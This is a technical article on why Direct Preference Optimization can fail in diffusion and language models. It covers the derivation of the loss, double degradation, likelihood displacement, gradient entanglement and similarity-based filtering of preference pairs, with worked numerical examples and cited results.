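# Failure Modes of Direct Preference Optimization in Generative Models

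## How direct preference optimization trains an image model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it for language models as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older method fits a separate reward model to the human choices, then trains the language model to score well on it, sampling new outputs from the language model throughout. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the sampling because it computes the loss, the number that training minimizes, directly from the human choices.

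Wallace and colleagues adapted the method to image generators later in 2023, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, and called it Diffusion-DPO. The DPO loss consists of probabilities, but there is no practical way to compute the probability of a given image under an image generator. Most of the adaptation therefore involves finding a substitute for that probability.

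### Diffusion and flow-matching models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Training runs in the other direction. It takes a clean image x_0, draws a step t between 1 and T (T is often 1000), and mixes in Gaussian noise, eps:

x_t = a_t · x_0 + s_t · eps

A fixed schedule sets the two coefficients, so that the image is almost intact at small t and almost pure noise at T. The network receives the noisy image x_t, the step t and the text prompt c, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared distance between the true and the predicted noise, averaged over images, steps and noise draws:

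denoising error = ‖eps − eps_model(x_t, t, c)‖²

To generate an image, the sampler repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and then removes part of it. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe this process as coarse to fine, with structure and detail becoming more coherent as the sampler removes noise.

DPO uses the denoising error as a stand-in for an image's likelihood. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) starts from a variational bound, a computable quantity that lies above the negative log-likelihood of the data, and simplifies it to a squared error. Lower error therefore suggests higher likelihood, but the error at one step with one noise draw is only a noisy sample of a bound, not a measurement of how probable the image is.

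Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3, use flow matching instead. They connect an image x_0 to a noise sample x_1 by a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, x_1 − x_0, and the loss is again a squared error. Most experiments on preference training still use two older diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

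The simplest way to adapt any of these models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the ordinary training on a chosen set of images. When researchers compare SFT with preference methods, they usually fine-tune on the preferred images and leave out the rejected ones, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) does for its baseline.

### From preferences to a loss

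A preference dataset holds triples: a prompt c, a preferred image x_w (the winner) and a rejected image x_l (the loser). It contains no scores. To get from choices to scores, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. This assumes that every image has a hidden reward r and that the chance of the winner beating the loser depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(x_w beats x_l) = sigmoid( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

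Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

If the reward were known, the training goal would be to maximise

average reward − beta · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model (a frozen copy from before preference training), and the KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety, where an unpenalised model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

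This goal has an exact solution, which is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

p_opt(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(c, x) / beta ) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to 1. To show that p_opt maximises the goal, we can divide the goal by −beta, which turns it into a quantity to minimise, and regroup the terms to get KL(p ‖ p_opt) − log Z(c). The second term does not depend on p, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when p equals p_opt.

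Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. The solution produces the better image 73% of the time at beta = 1 and 98% of the time at beta = 0.25. Lai and colleagues likewise write that a small beta lets reward dominate, which reduces diversity and risks unstable training, while a large beta keeps the model near the reference and limits the gain. An image that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero at any beta, because the formula only reweights the reference model's probabilities.

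The step that gives DPO its name is to read the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(c, x) = beta · log( p_opt(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + beta · log Z(c)

so any model defines an implicit reward through its log-ratio to the reference. Z(c) is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both images of a pair, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference. It cancels. Putting the model in training in place of p_opt and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

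loss = −log sigmoid( beta · [ log( p(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ) − log( p(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ) ] )

The KL penalty is no longer a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model.

Each gradient step raises the log-likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The same weight scales both changes. It is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero once the ranking is clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

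### From likelihoods to denoising errors

The probabilities in this loss are easy to compute for a language model, which already calculates one for every word. A diffusion model produces an image through a chain of noisy ones, and the probability of the finished image is an integral over every chain that could have led to it. Diffusion-DPO takes several steps to avoid computing this integral.

It first defines the reward on a complete denoising path x_T, ..., x_1, x_0 instead of on a single image, and the KL penalty now compares distributions over paths. The algebra above stays the same. But the dataset contains only the end point of each path, so the loss has to average over all the paths the model might have taken to x_w or x_l, and that average is inside the log-sigmoid.

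Jensen's inequality moves the average outside the −log sigmoid function. Because this function is convex, its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values. The rearranged formula is therefore an upper bound on the loss, and training can lower this bound instead. A path's probability is a product of T single-step probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum of T terms. Diffusion-DPO draws one step at random, multiplies its term by T and applies Jensen's inequality again. A training pair then needs one noise level rather than the whole chain.

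In principle, the noisy images should come from the model's own denoising paths that end at the given image, but sampling those paths is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the forward process, adding noise to x_w and x_l as in ordinary training. The derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) marks this step as an approximation, whereas the earlier step was an inequality. The resulting formula is therefore no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the loss it replaced.

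Finally, every denoising step is a Gaussian. Comparing the model's Gaussian with the true one leaves a squared error between predicted and true noise, times a weight that depends on t, and in practice this weight becomes a constant. The result is a loss that any diffusion training script can compute:

L_w = ‖eps − model(noisy winner)‖² − ‖eps − reference(noisy winner)‖²

L_l = ‖eps − model(noisy loser)‖² − ‖eps − reference(noisy loser)‖²

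loss = −log sigmoid( −beta · (L_w − L_l) )

L_w is the winner loss and L_l is the loser loss. L_w is negative when the model denoises the winner better than the reference model does, and L_l is positive when it denoises the loser worse. Their difference, L_w − L_l, is the margin, which training lowers. Beta has a minus sign in front of it because high likelihood corresponds to low error. Beta includes T and the constant weight. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also put a factor of one half before each squared error, which only rescales beta. Like Lai and colleagues, they give both images in a pair the same noise at the same step, which reduces the variance of the comparison.

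*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) argues that using the forward process in place of the model's own paths introduces errors and makes training inefficient. It instead builds deterministic paths with an auxiliary model, but concedes that the error of this method is not necessarily smaller, only easier to control. The theoretical objection is fair, but it does not establish how much of any failure in practice comes from this substitution.

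Flow-matching models need one more step, because their usual sampler is deterministic and has no step-by-step probabilities to compare. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the sampler as a random process with the same distribution of images at every time. The steps of this process are Gaussian, so the same derivation applies, and the loss keeps its form with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

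At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so L_w and L_l are both zero and the loss is −log sigmoid(0) = 0.693 for any pair of images. Suppose that for one pair the reference model's error is 1.0 on the winner and 1.1 on the loser, and that after some training the model's errors are 0.7 and 1.2. Then L_w = −0.3, L_l = 0.1 and the margin is −0.4. With beta = 5, the loss is −log sigmoid(2) = 0.127. The weight on the gradient, beta · sigmoid(beta · margin), has dropped from 2.5 to 0.60, about a quarter of its starting value. If the margin had instead risen to +0.4, the loss would be 2.127 and the weight 4.40.

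In practice, beta is far larger. Li and colleagues give 2500 as an example, and at that setting a margin of −0.0008 reduces the loss to 0.127. They attribute to this large constant the volatile gradient weights and oversized updates, which existing methods limit with gradient clipping and learning rates as small as 10^−8. Li and colleagues also interpret Diffusion-DPO as SFT on the winner combined with reversed SFT on the loser, with both sharing one weight.

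### Data, measures and early results

The standard training set is Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again. The first version has over 500,000 examples from about 35,000 prompts, and the second has more than a million. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned SD 1.5) and early variants of SDXL. Prompt coverage is uneven, as Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the examples use a prompt that recurs more than 50 times.

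Later results rely on these measures:

- PickScore is a scoring model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic; it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing.
- HPS v2 is a similar model from Wu and colleagues, who trained it on 645,090 human choices and supply test prompts in four styles (animation, concept art, painting and photo).
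- ImageReward, from *ImageReward* (2023), learned from 136,892 pairs that trained annotators had ranked.
- CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its prompt according to CLIP, a general model that maps pictures and text into one space.
- GenEval, by Ghosh (2023), in *GenEval*, uses object detectors to check whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position; it has 553 prompts, and the best method in *RAISE* (2026) scores 0.94 out of 1.
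- DPG-Bench, from *ELLA* (2024), gives the model long, dense prompts and scores each image through a series of questions about its content.
- ImgEdit, from *ImgEdit* (2025), tests image editing with a basic, a challenging and a multi-turn suite.
- GEdit-Bench tests editing too, with prompts that *InternVL-U* (2026) describes as varied and drawn from real editing needs.

PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward are models of human taste that score one image at a time, so their scores can't show that a hundred images from a hundred seeds look alike. PickScore is also a weaker test of models trained on Pick-a-Pic, because it was trained on preferences from the same source. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that it sometimes gives the prettier image a higher score than the one that follows the prompt.

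The early evidence for Diffusion-DPO was good. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and reported that human raters preferred its images to those of the original SDXL, and even to those of a larger version with an added refinement model. Later groups re-tested the method as a baseline for their own. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) gives these scores on prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with an additional aesthetics score that rates how attractive an image looks:

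| Model | PickScore | HPS | CLIP score | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.2203 | 0.2661 | 0.3609 | 5.9892 | 0.5111 |
| SDXL with SFT | 0.2224 | 0.2675 | 0.3624 | 5.9239 | 0.5834 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 0.2256 | 0.2709 | 0.3722 | 5.9890 | 0.7584 |

Diffusion-DPO beats the base model on every measure except aesthetics, where it makes no difference. A second re-test, in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), also shows an improvement, with mean ImageReward rising from 0.56 to 0.80.

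The results for SFT are less settled. SFT slightly improves most measures in this table, but in the same work it lowers both HPS (0.2714 to 0.2701) and CLIP score (0.3551 to 0.3531) on PartiPrompts, a broad set of test prompts. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) found that SFT greatly improved SD 1.5 but made SDXL worse, and explained that the Pick-a-Pic images are better than those SD 1.5 produces but worse than SDXL's. *InPO* (2025) agrees about the quality of the images, but reports that Diffusion-DPO still improves both models.

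If that is right, SDXL has little to gain from imitating the winners. It benefits from the contrast between winner and loser. The loss creates that contrast by pushing the model away from the loser, which is also how the problems begin.

The loss can fall while the model's error rises on both images of a pair, a double degradation that Fu and colleagues observed on SD 1.5. When the winner and loser look much alike, training the model away from the loser can also make the winner less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. The model's outputs can become less varied until different seeds or prompts give similar pictures, which is mode collapse. The model can also lose structural fidelity, getting layout, geometry or a person's identity wrong, or changing parts of a picture that the edit instruction didn't cover.

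## Why the loss can fall while both images in a pair get worse

Double degradation is possible because the Diffusion-DPO loss contains the winner loss and the loser loss only as a difference, L_w − L_l. Adding the same amount to both leaves the margin where it was, and the loss with it. With beta = 5, these three pairs have the same loss:

| L_w | L_l | Margin | Loss | Model compared with the reference |
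|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.127 | better on both images |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.127 | better on the winner, worse on the loser |
| +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.127 | worse on both images |

The middle row shows what Lai and colleagues describe as the intended effect. The gradient weight is 0.60 in every row, so the model gets no extra correction on pairs where it has become worse. A larger beta doesn't help, because beta multiplies only the margin, where any shift common to both images has already cancelled.

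The loss can fall while both images get worse because the subtraction that removes Z(c), the step that made DPO practical, also removes anything else the two rewards share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, for language models, the loss decreases when the change in the chosen output's log-probability, measured against the reference, is greater than the change in the rejected output's. Both changes can be negative, so if the chosen output's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected output's by 2, the loss still decreases. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the optimum, where the loss determines the rewards only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so even the best response can lose reward throughout training without contradicting the objective.

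### The winner's error has a floor and the loser's has no ceiling

One reason training might lower the loss while making both images worse is that a squared error can't go below zero but can grow without limit. If the reference model's error on the winner is 1.0, L_w can't go below −1.0, and in practice it stops well short of that because no network can recover the exact noise from a noisy image. The loser's error keeps growing as long as the predictions move away from the true noise. With reference errors of 1.0 on both images, a margin of −3 requires the loser's error to at least triple, however well the model learns the winner.

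The gradients have the same asymmetry. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is twice the gap between the predicted and true noise, so it shrinks as the winner improves and grows as the loser gets worse. When the error is 0.25 on the winner and 4 on the loser, the gradient on the loser's prediction is four times as large. The shared weight multiplies both gradients, so it doesn't change that ratio. The weight shrinks as the margin widens, but −log sigmoid approaches zero only as the margin goes to minus infinity, so making the loser worse always lowers the loss further.

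*PrefPI* (2026) describes this shortcut for a diffusion policy that generates trajectories and then trains on its own better and worse attempts. The objective can improve when error rises on the unpreferred samples, even if the preferred ones don't improve. To stabilize this baseline, the experimenters reset the reference model to the previous policy each round and drew the pairs from rolling buffers of 40 preferred and 50 unpreferred episodes.

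### Why the ideal solution gives no protection

DPO's ideal solution, the reweighted reference distribution, fixes the free constant only if the training data cover all possible outputs. The constant is then fixed because the probabilities of those outputs must add up to 1.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a model that minimises the DPO loss will still minimise it if its probabilities for a prompt's training outputs are all multiplied by the same factor and the remaining probability is distributed over other outputs in any way. Suppose a prompt has two training outputs, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives them 0.003 and 0.001 has the same ratio and the same loss, but the other 99.6% of its probability could go to any other outputs.

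A diffusion model can get worse at denoising every image at once, because its denoising errors have no fixed total. In a language model, by contrast, the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so if both training responses become less likely, some other response must become more likely.

Finite data cause a second problem. If two images differ in reward by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, so a small margin fits the preference. But if the dataset contains the pair only once, with one recorded choice, the winner's observed win rate is 100% and the best-fitting margin is infinite. The winner can supply only a limited part of that margin, so the rest has to come from the loser. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) cites a related finding by Azar and colleagues (2023) that the KL constraint weakens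 as preferences become more deterministic. In practice, the main limits on the model are then a small learning rate and a limited number of training steps.

### Training curves on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Fu and colleagues tracked L_w and L_l while fine-tuning SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. Their runs lasted 2,000 steps, with a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 10^−8. The margin became more and more negative, as it should, but both losses tended to rise, the loser's faster than the winner's. By the end, the model denoised the preferred images worse than SD 1.5 did before fine-tuning.

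Fu and colleagues also sampled images from the model every 500 steps, and the later ones are oversaturated, with distorted shapes and texture artefacts. They conclude that the model widened the gap between preferred and rejected images by making the rejected ones worse, and that this eventually damaged the preferred ones too.

The paper runs the same test on two other objectives. DMPO (Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization) shows the same upward drift in L_w, although this curve comes from the paper's own implementation because no official code was found. The paper does not report the drift for DSPO (Direct Score Preference Optimization), and attributes this to DSPO giving the winner more weight as training proceeds. Double degradation therefore depends on how the objective balances the two images and is not inevitable in preference training.

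*Beyond Binary Preference* reports similar curves from separate experiments, in which widening the DPO margin often worsened the fit on both positive and negative samples. Its own stabilised training reached a clearly lower loss on the positive samples. The paper leaves to future work the ideal case, in which the model improves on the winner while getting worse on the loser. Both papers use these curves to motivate their own remedies, so measurements from a group with no method to promote would be useful.

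### Likelihood displacement in language models

The problem was already known from text models. Pal and colleagues are usually credited with identifying it, in *Smaug* in early 2024. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) lists five other groups who saw it that year and names it likelihood displacement, which occurs when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. If this happens in a single pair, the log-likelihood of the rejected response must have fallen by more, since otherwise the margin could not have improved. Double degradation is the counterpart in diffusion models, where error rises on both images.

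In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B with DPO and found that the average log-likelihood of both the winning and losing responses also fell on held-out test data. They tried multiplying the loser's term in the loss by a factor below 1 and proved that a smaller factor can raise the winner's likelihood but reduce its margin over the loser. On test pairs, they found that this change would raise the winner's likelihood relative to plain DPO in 71.4% of cases and reduce the margin in 81.7%.

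Researchers first attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training each of three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) with DPO on a single prompt, where the preferred and rejected answers were one token each, such as "No" and "Never". The probability of the preferred token still dropped at some point in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. They found similar results in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

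Several groups look for the cause in the gradient of the loss. Feng and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to each output's probability ratio, which is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. If that ratio is 1.5 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser, the loss is three times as sensitive to the loser's ratio as to the winner's. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same imbalance from the raw probabilities and concludes that DPO concentrates its updates on the loser. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the imbalance to the curvature of the logarithm, which amplifies changes in small probabilities, and finds that the lost probability moves to responses outside the training data.

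These analyses show why the winner might improve slowly, but not why it would get worse. The imbalance also depends on the choice of units, because the two derivatives are equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. The winner can get worse because both outputs share the network's parameters, so an update against the loser can also lower the winner, particularly if the two are similar. Ma and colleagues leave out this interaction for simplicity by treating the gradients of different responses as nearly perpendicular. They do show, in a simulation with 100 possible responses, that DPO's updates strayed far from what the model normally produces when the pairs covered all responses evenly, but that DPO behaved much like PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, when the pairs came from the model's own outputs. Pick-a-Pic pairs come from other models, which is closer to the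 case where the updates strayed.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another explanation, the squeezing effect. Under this explanation, DPO moves probability from all other responses to the one the model already gives the highest probability.

Kim and colleagues prove a more exact result. One DPO step raises an output's likelihood if the output won a larger share of its recorded comparisons than its average probability of winning them under the current model, and lowers it if the share was smaller. The likelihood stays the same if the two are equal or if the output never appears in the data.

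Some winning images should become less likely. In Pick-a-Pic, the chosen image stays on screen for the next comparison, so an image can win twice and then lose, for a win rate of 67%. If the model implies a win rate of 80%, a DPO step correctly lowers that image's likelihood.

But an output that won all its comparisons has a win rate of 100%, and any finite margin implies a lower rate, so by the theorem its likelihood should always rise. The theorem does not account for displacement because its formula includes only the output's own gradient, not the effect of updates to other outputs. In one experiment, a single step on one pair raised the likelihood of the winner and of a response similar in meaning to it, and lowered the loser's. After one step on a whole dataset, the likelihood of many winners fell, which Kim and colleagues, who ran both experiments, attribute partly to correlations between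 responses.

That can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues saw winners become less likely even with only one pair in the data. However, Kim and colleagues measured a single step, whereas Razin and colleagues followed a full training run. In Razin and colleagues' main tests, the preferred token also began with a probability between 0.65 and 0.99. At 0.99 it can barely rise, so the margin can widen almost only by making the rejected token less likely.

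### When a lower likelihood does harm

A fall in the winner's likelihood need not be a failure at all. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it is what DPO should produce. Their argument rests on an identity:

average of log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) over the reference model's outputs = −KL(p_ref ‖ p)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio, which starts at zero, falls below zero as soon as training changes the model. If a reference model produces two outputs equally often, and training raises the better one to 73% and lowers the other to 27%, the average log-ratio falls to −0.12.

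As this example shows, the identity doesn't imply that the winner itself becomes less likely. To show that winners become less likely on average, Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the reference model was first fine-tuned on them, as is common for language models. The winners are then typical outputs of the reference model, so their average likelihood has to fall. When they trained the language model Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, both the chosen and the rejected summaries became less likely if fine-tuning came first. Without it there was no clear trend, and the likelihood of the chosen summaries stayed above its starting value. They warn that DPO after this fine-tuning makes all of the training data less likely in favour of extrapolated responses, which could lead to overfitting.

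The argument fits SD 1.5 poorly because the winners in Pick-a-Pic are not typical outputs of that model, so it had plenty to learn from them. In Fu and colleagues' own comparison on the HPS v2 prompts, plain SFT raised mean ImageReward from −0.05 to 0.66, while Diffusion-DPO raised it only to 0.17. With that much room for improvement, the model did not have to get worse at denoising the winners.

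For language models, the damage depends on where the lost probability goes. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, so the meaning survived. They call this shift benign. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and variants of "Yes" gained, which they call catastrophic. This also happened in a realistic task, where training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

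Chen and colleagues found that the type of task matters too. They compared DPO with NCA, which trains the likelihood of each response separately and so keeps the winner's from falling. On eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, DPO lowered the average score of Mixtral-8×7B from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. They suggest that a falling likelihood does the most harm when the winner is the correct answer. For open-ended instructions, where the winner is only the better of two attempts, they think DPO may be more suitable. This explanation fits their results, but NCA uses a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of likelihood.

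Denoising error can rise without a visible loss of image quality. The error measures how well the model can reconstruct particular Pick-a-Pic images from noise, and a model can get worse at this while still producing pictures that people like. In Fu and colleagues' tests on the HPS v2 prompts, Diffusion-DPO scored above the original SD 1.5 on all five automatic measures, with PickScore rising from 0.2088 to 0.2131 and HPS from 0.2697 to 0.2743. Its images won 66.75% of the head-to-head comparisons, averaged over the five measures. These scores may not come from the same run as the loss curves, though, because Fu and colleagues used publicly released models for their baselines where they could.

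The longer training runs on SD 1.5 show the relationship more clearly because the model was scored throughout training. PickScore and HPS rose at first, then levelled off or declined. By these measures, the model did improve early on, even though L_w was rising. The damage appeared later, when the scores stopped improving and the images became saturated and distorted. On FLUX.1-dev, a larger model, an aggressive learning rate made every score fall below that of the original model.

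## Why similar pairs make the model unlearn the preferred image

The model uses the same weights for the preferred and rejected images, so whether a training step makes it better or worse at the preferred image depends on how the gradients of the two losses overlap.

### The condition for a single training step

Let g_w be the gradient of the winner loss with respect to the network's weights, and g_l the gradient of the loser loss. The gradient of the DPO loss is a positive number times g_w − g_l. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by −eta · (g_w − g_l), where eta is the learning rate times that number. For a small step, each loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this change in the weights:

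change in L_w ≈ −eta · (|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)

change in L_l ≈ eta · (|g_l|² − g_w·g_l)

change in margin ≈ −eta · |g_w − g_l|²

The third expression is never positive, so a small enough step never worsens the margin, but it can still raise the winner loss. In the first expression, |g_w|² is the improvement from training on the winner, and g_w·g_l is the harm from training against the loser. The winner loss rises when g_w·g_l is larger than |g_w|².

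Suppose g_w = (1, 0), g_l = (2, 1) and eta = 0.1. Then |g_w|² is 1 and g_w·g_l is 2, so the winner loss rises by 0.1. The loser loss rises by 0.3, and the margin still improves by 0.2. Other gradients can produce the same improvement in very different ways:

| g_w | g_l | Change in L_w | Change in L_l | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
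| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In the first row the gradients are perpendicular, and DPO works as intended. In the last row the winner has the longer gradient, and the model gets better at denoising both images.

Equivalently, the winner loss rises when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is greater than |g_w| / |g_l|. In the example, the cosine is 0.89 and the ratio is 0.45. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the winner gets worse only if the loser's gradient is longer. Two identical images with identical noise have equal gradients, so the step does nothing. Harmful pairs are similar enough for their gradients to point in similar directions, but different enough for the loser's to be longer. Scaling down the loser's gradient, as Diffusion-SDPO does, reduces the damage term directly.

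Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived this condition for language models in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and named the effect gradient entanglement. They report that the rejected response often had the longer gradient, so both responses became less likely.

When a batch has many pairs, the winner's gradient also overlaps with the gradients of every other pair. This is the interference that Kim and colleagues observed. Razin and colleagues prove that an extra pair does harm if the winner appears in it as the loser. Pick-a-Pic has many such cases, because the winner of one comparison can lose the next. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, so they hold only roughly for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately.

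### Shared words in language models

Because a language model generates a response one token at a time, we can work out which tokens lose probability. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that differ in a single token, assuming that the model finds the shared tokens after it more probable in the chosen response than in the rejected one. In the chosen response, one DPO step then leaves the probability of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises that of the differing token, and lowers that of the later tokens. If the shared ending is long enough, these losses can outweigh the gain, making the chosen response less probable overall.

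*TAB-PO* (2026) explains that before the first difference, both responses have the same tokens after the same text, so their gradients cancel exactly. After it, even the same punctuation mark follows different text, so the gradients need not cancel. The cancellation also prevents DPO from strengthening a shared token to which the model assigns too low a probability.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen answer became less likely, and a longer shared ending made the drop larger.

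That seems to conflict with the single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, where the preferred token lost probability even though there was no shared ending. But the theory behind the GPT-2 result assumes that training changes only the last layer. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can't lose probability on a single pair if the hidden embedding, the vector the network computes from the prompt, stays fixed. The losses in their experiments must therefore involve changes to this vector.

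Their theory also explains why probability can move to a word with the opposite meaning. The model stores an output vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. If the two tokens are "No" and "Never", subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, presumably including the negation. The remaining direction can match "Yes" better than "No".

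### A similarity score that predicts the damage

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one:

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for the winner loss, with embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes a single pass through the data. The full theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, and CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1. On average, over 69% of the true coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested.

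They tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, then taking 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking and training a separate model on each subset. Preferred responses lost more likelihood in higher-scoring subsets and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring ones. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the final embeddings alone predicted the loss. Two responses can therefore look different as text and still be similar inside the model.

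The score depends partly on response length. Nearly all the embeddings had positive dot products with one another, so more tokens produced a larger sum, and high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues corrected for length before using the score to filter data.

They applied this filter to the safety experiment in which DPO more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate. The same training cut Gemma-2B-IT's rate from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models generated the training responses and already refused most unsafe prompts, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. For these pairs, DPO lowered the likelihood of one refusal relative to another. Pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, and training on either kind alone also reduced the refusal rate.

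Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again, so filtering this dataset effectively meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusals more.

### Matched pairs in video

Video training gives a good reason to make pairs more alike. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary pairs teach a video model to avoid motion. Current generators produce clean slow clips but often add distorted limbs or flicker to fast ones. If two clips start from independent noise, one may be nearly still and clean while the other has the requested movement and visible faults, and annotators tend to choose the clean one. Some automatic judges have the same bias. VisionReward, a model that scores videos, rated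 a single repeated frame above the original clip in 68% to 71% of comparisons.

To remove this bias, Wu and colleagues built each pair from one real video. They mixed the video with noise, at a level between 0.65 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is pure noise, and had the model denoise it twice with different noise. Early denoising steps determine the overall motion, so both copies keep the movement of the real clip and differ mainly in detail. The table gives VisionReward's scores on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion. The last row uses a separate label for each second of video:

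| Training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| DPO, independent pairs | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| DPO, matched pairs | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DPO, matched pairs with segment labels | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

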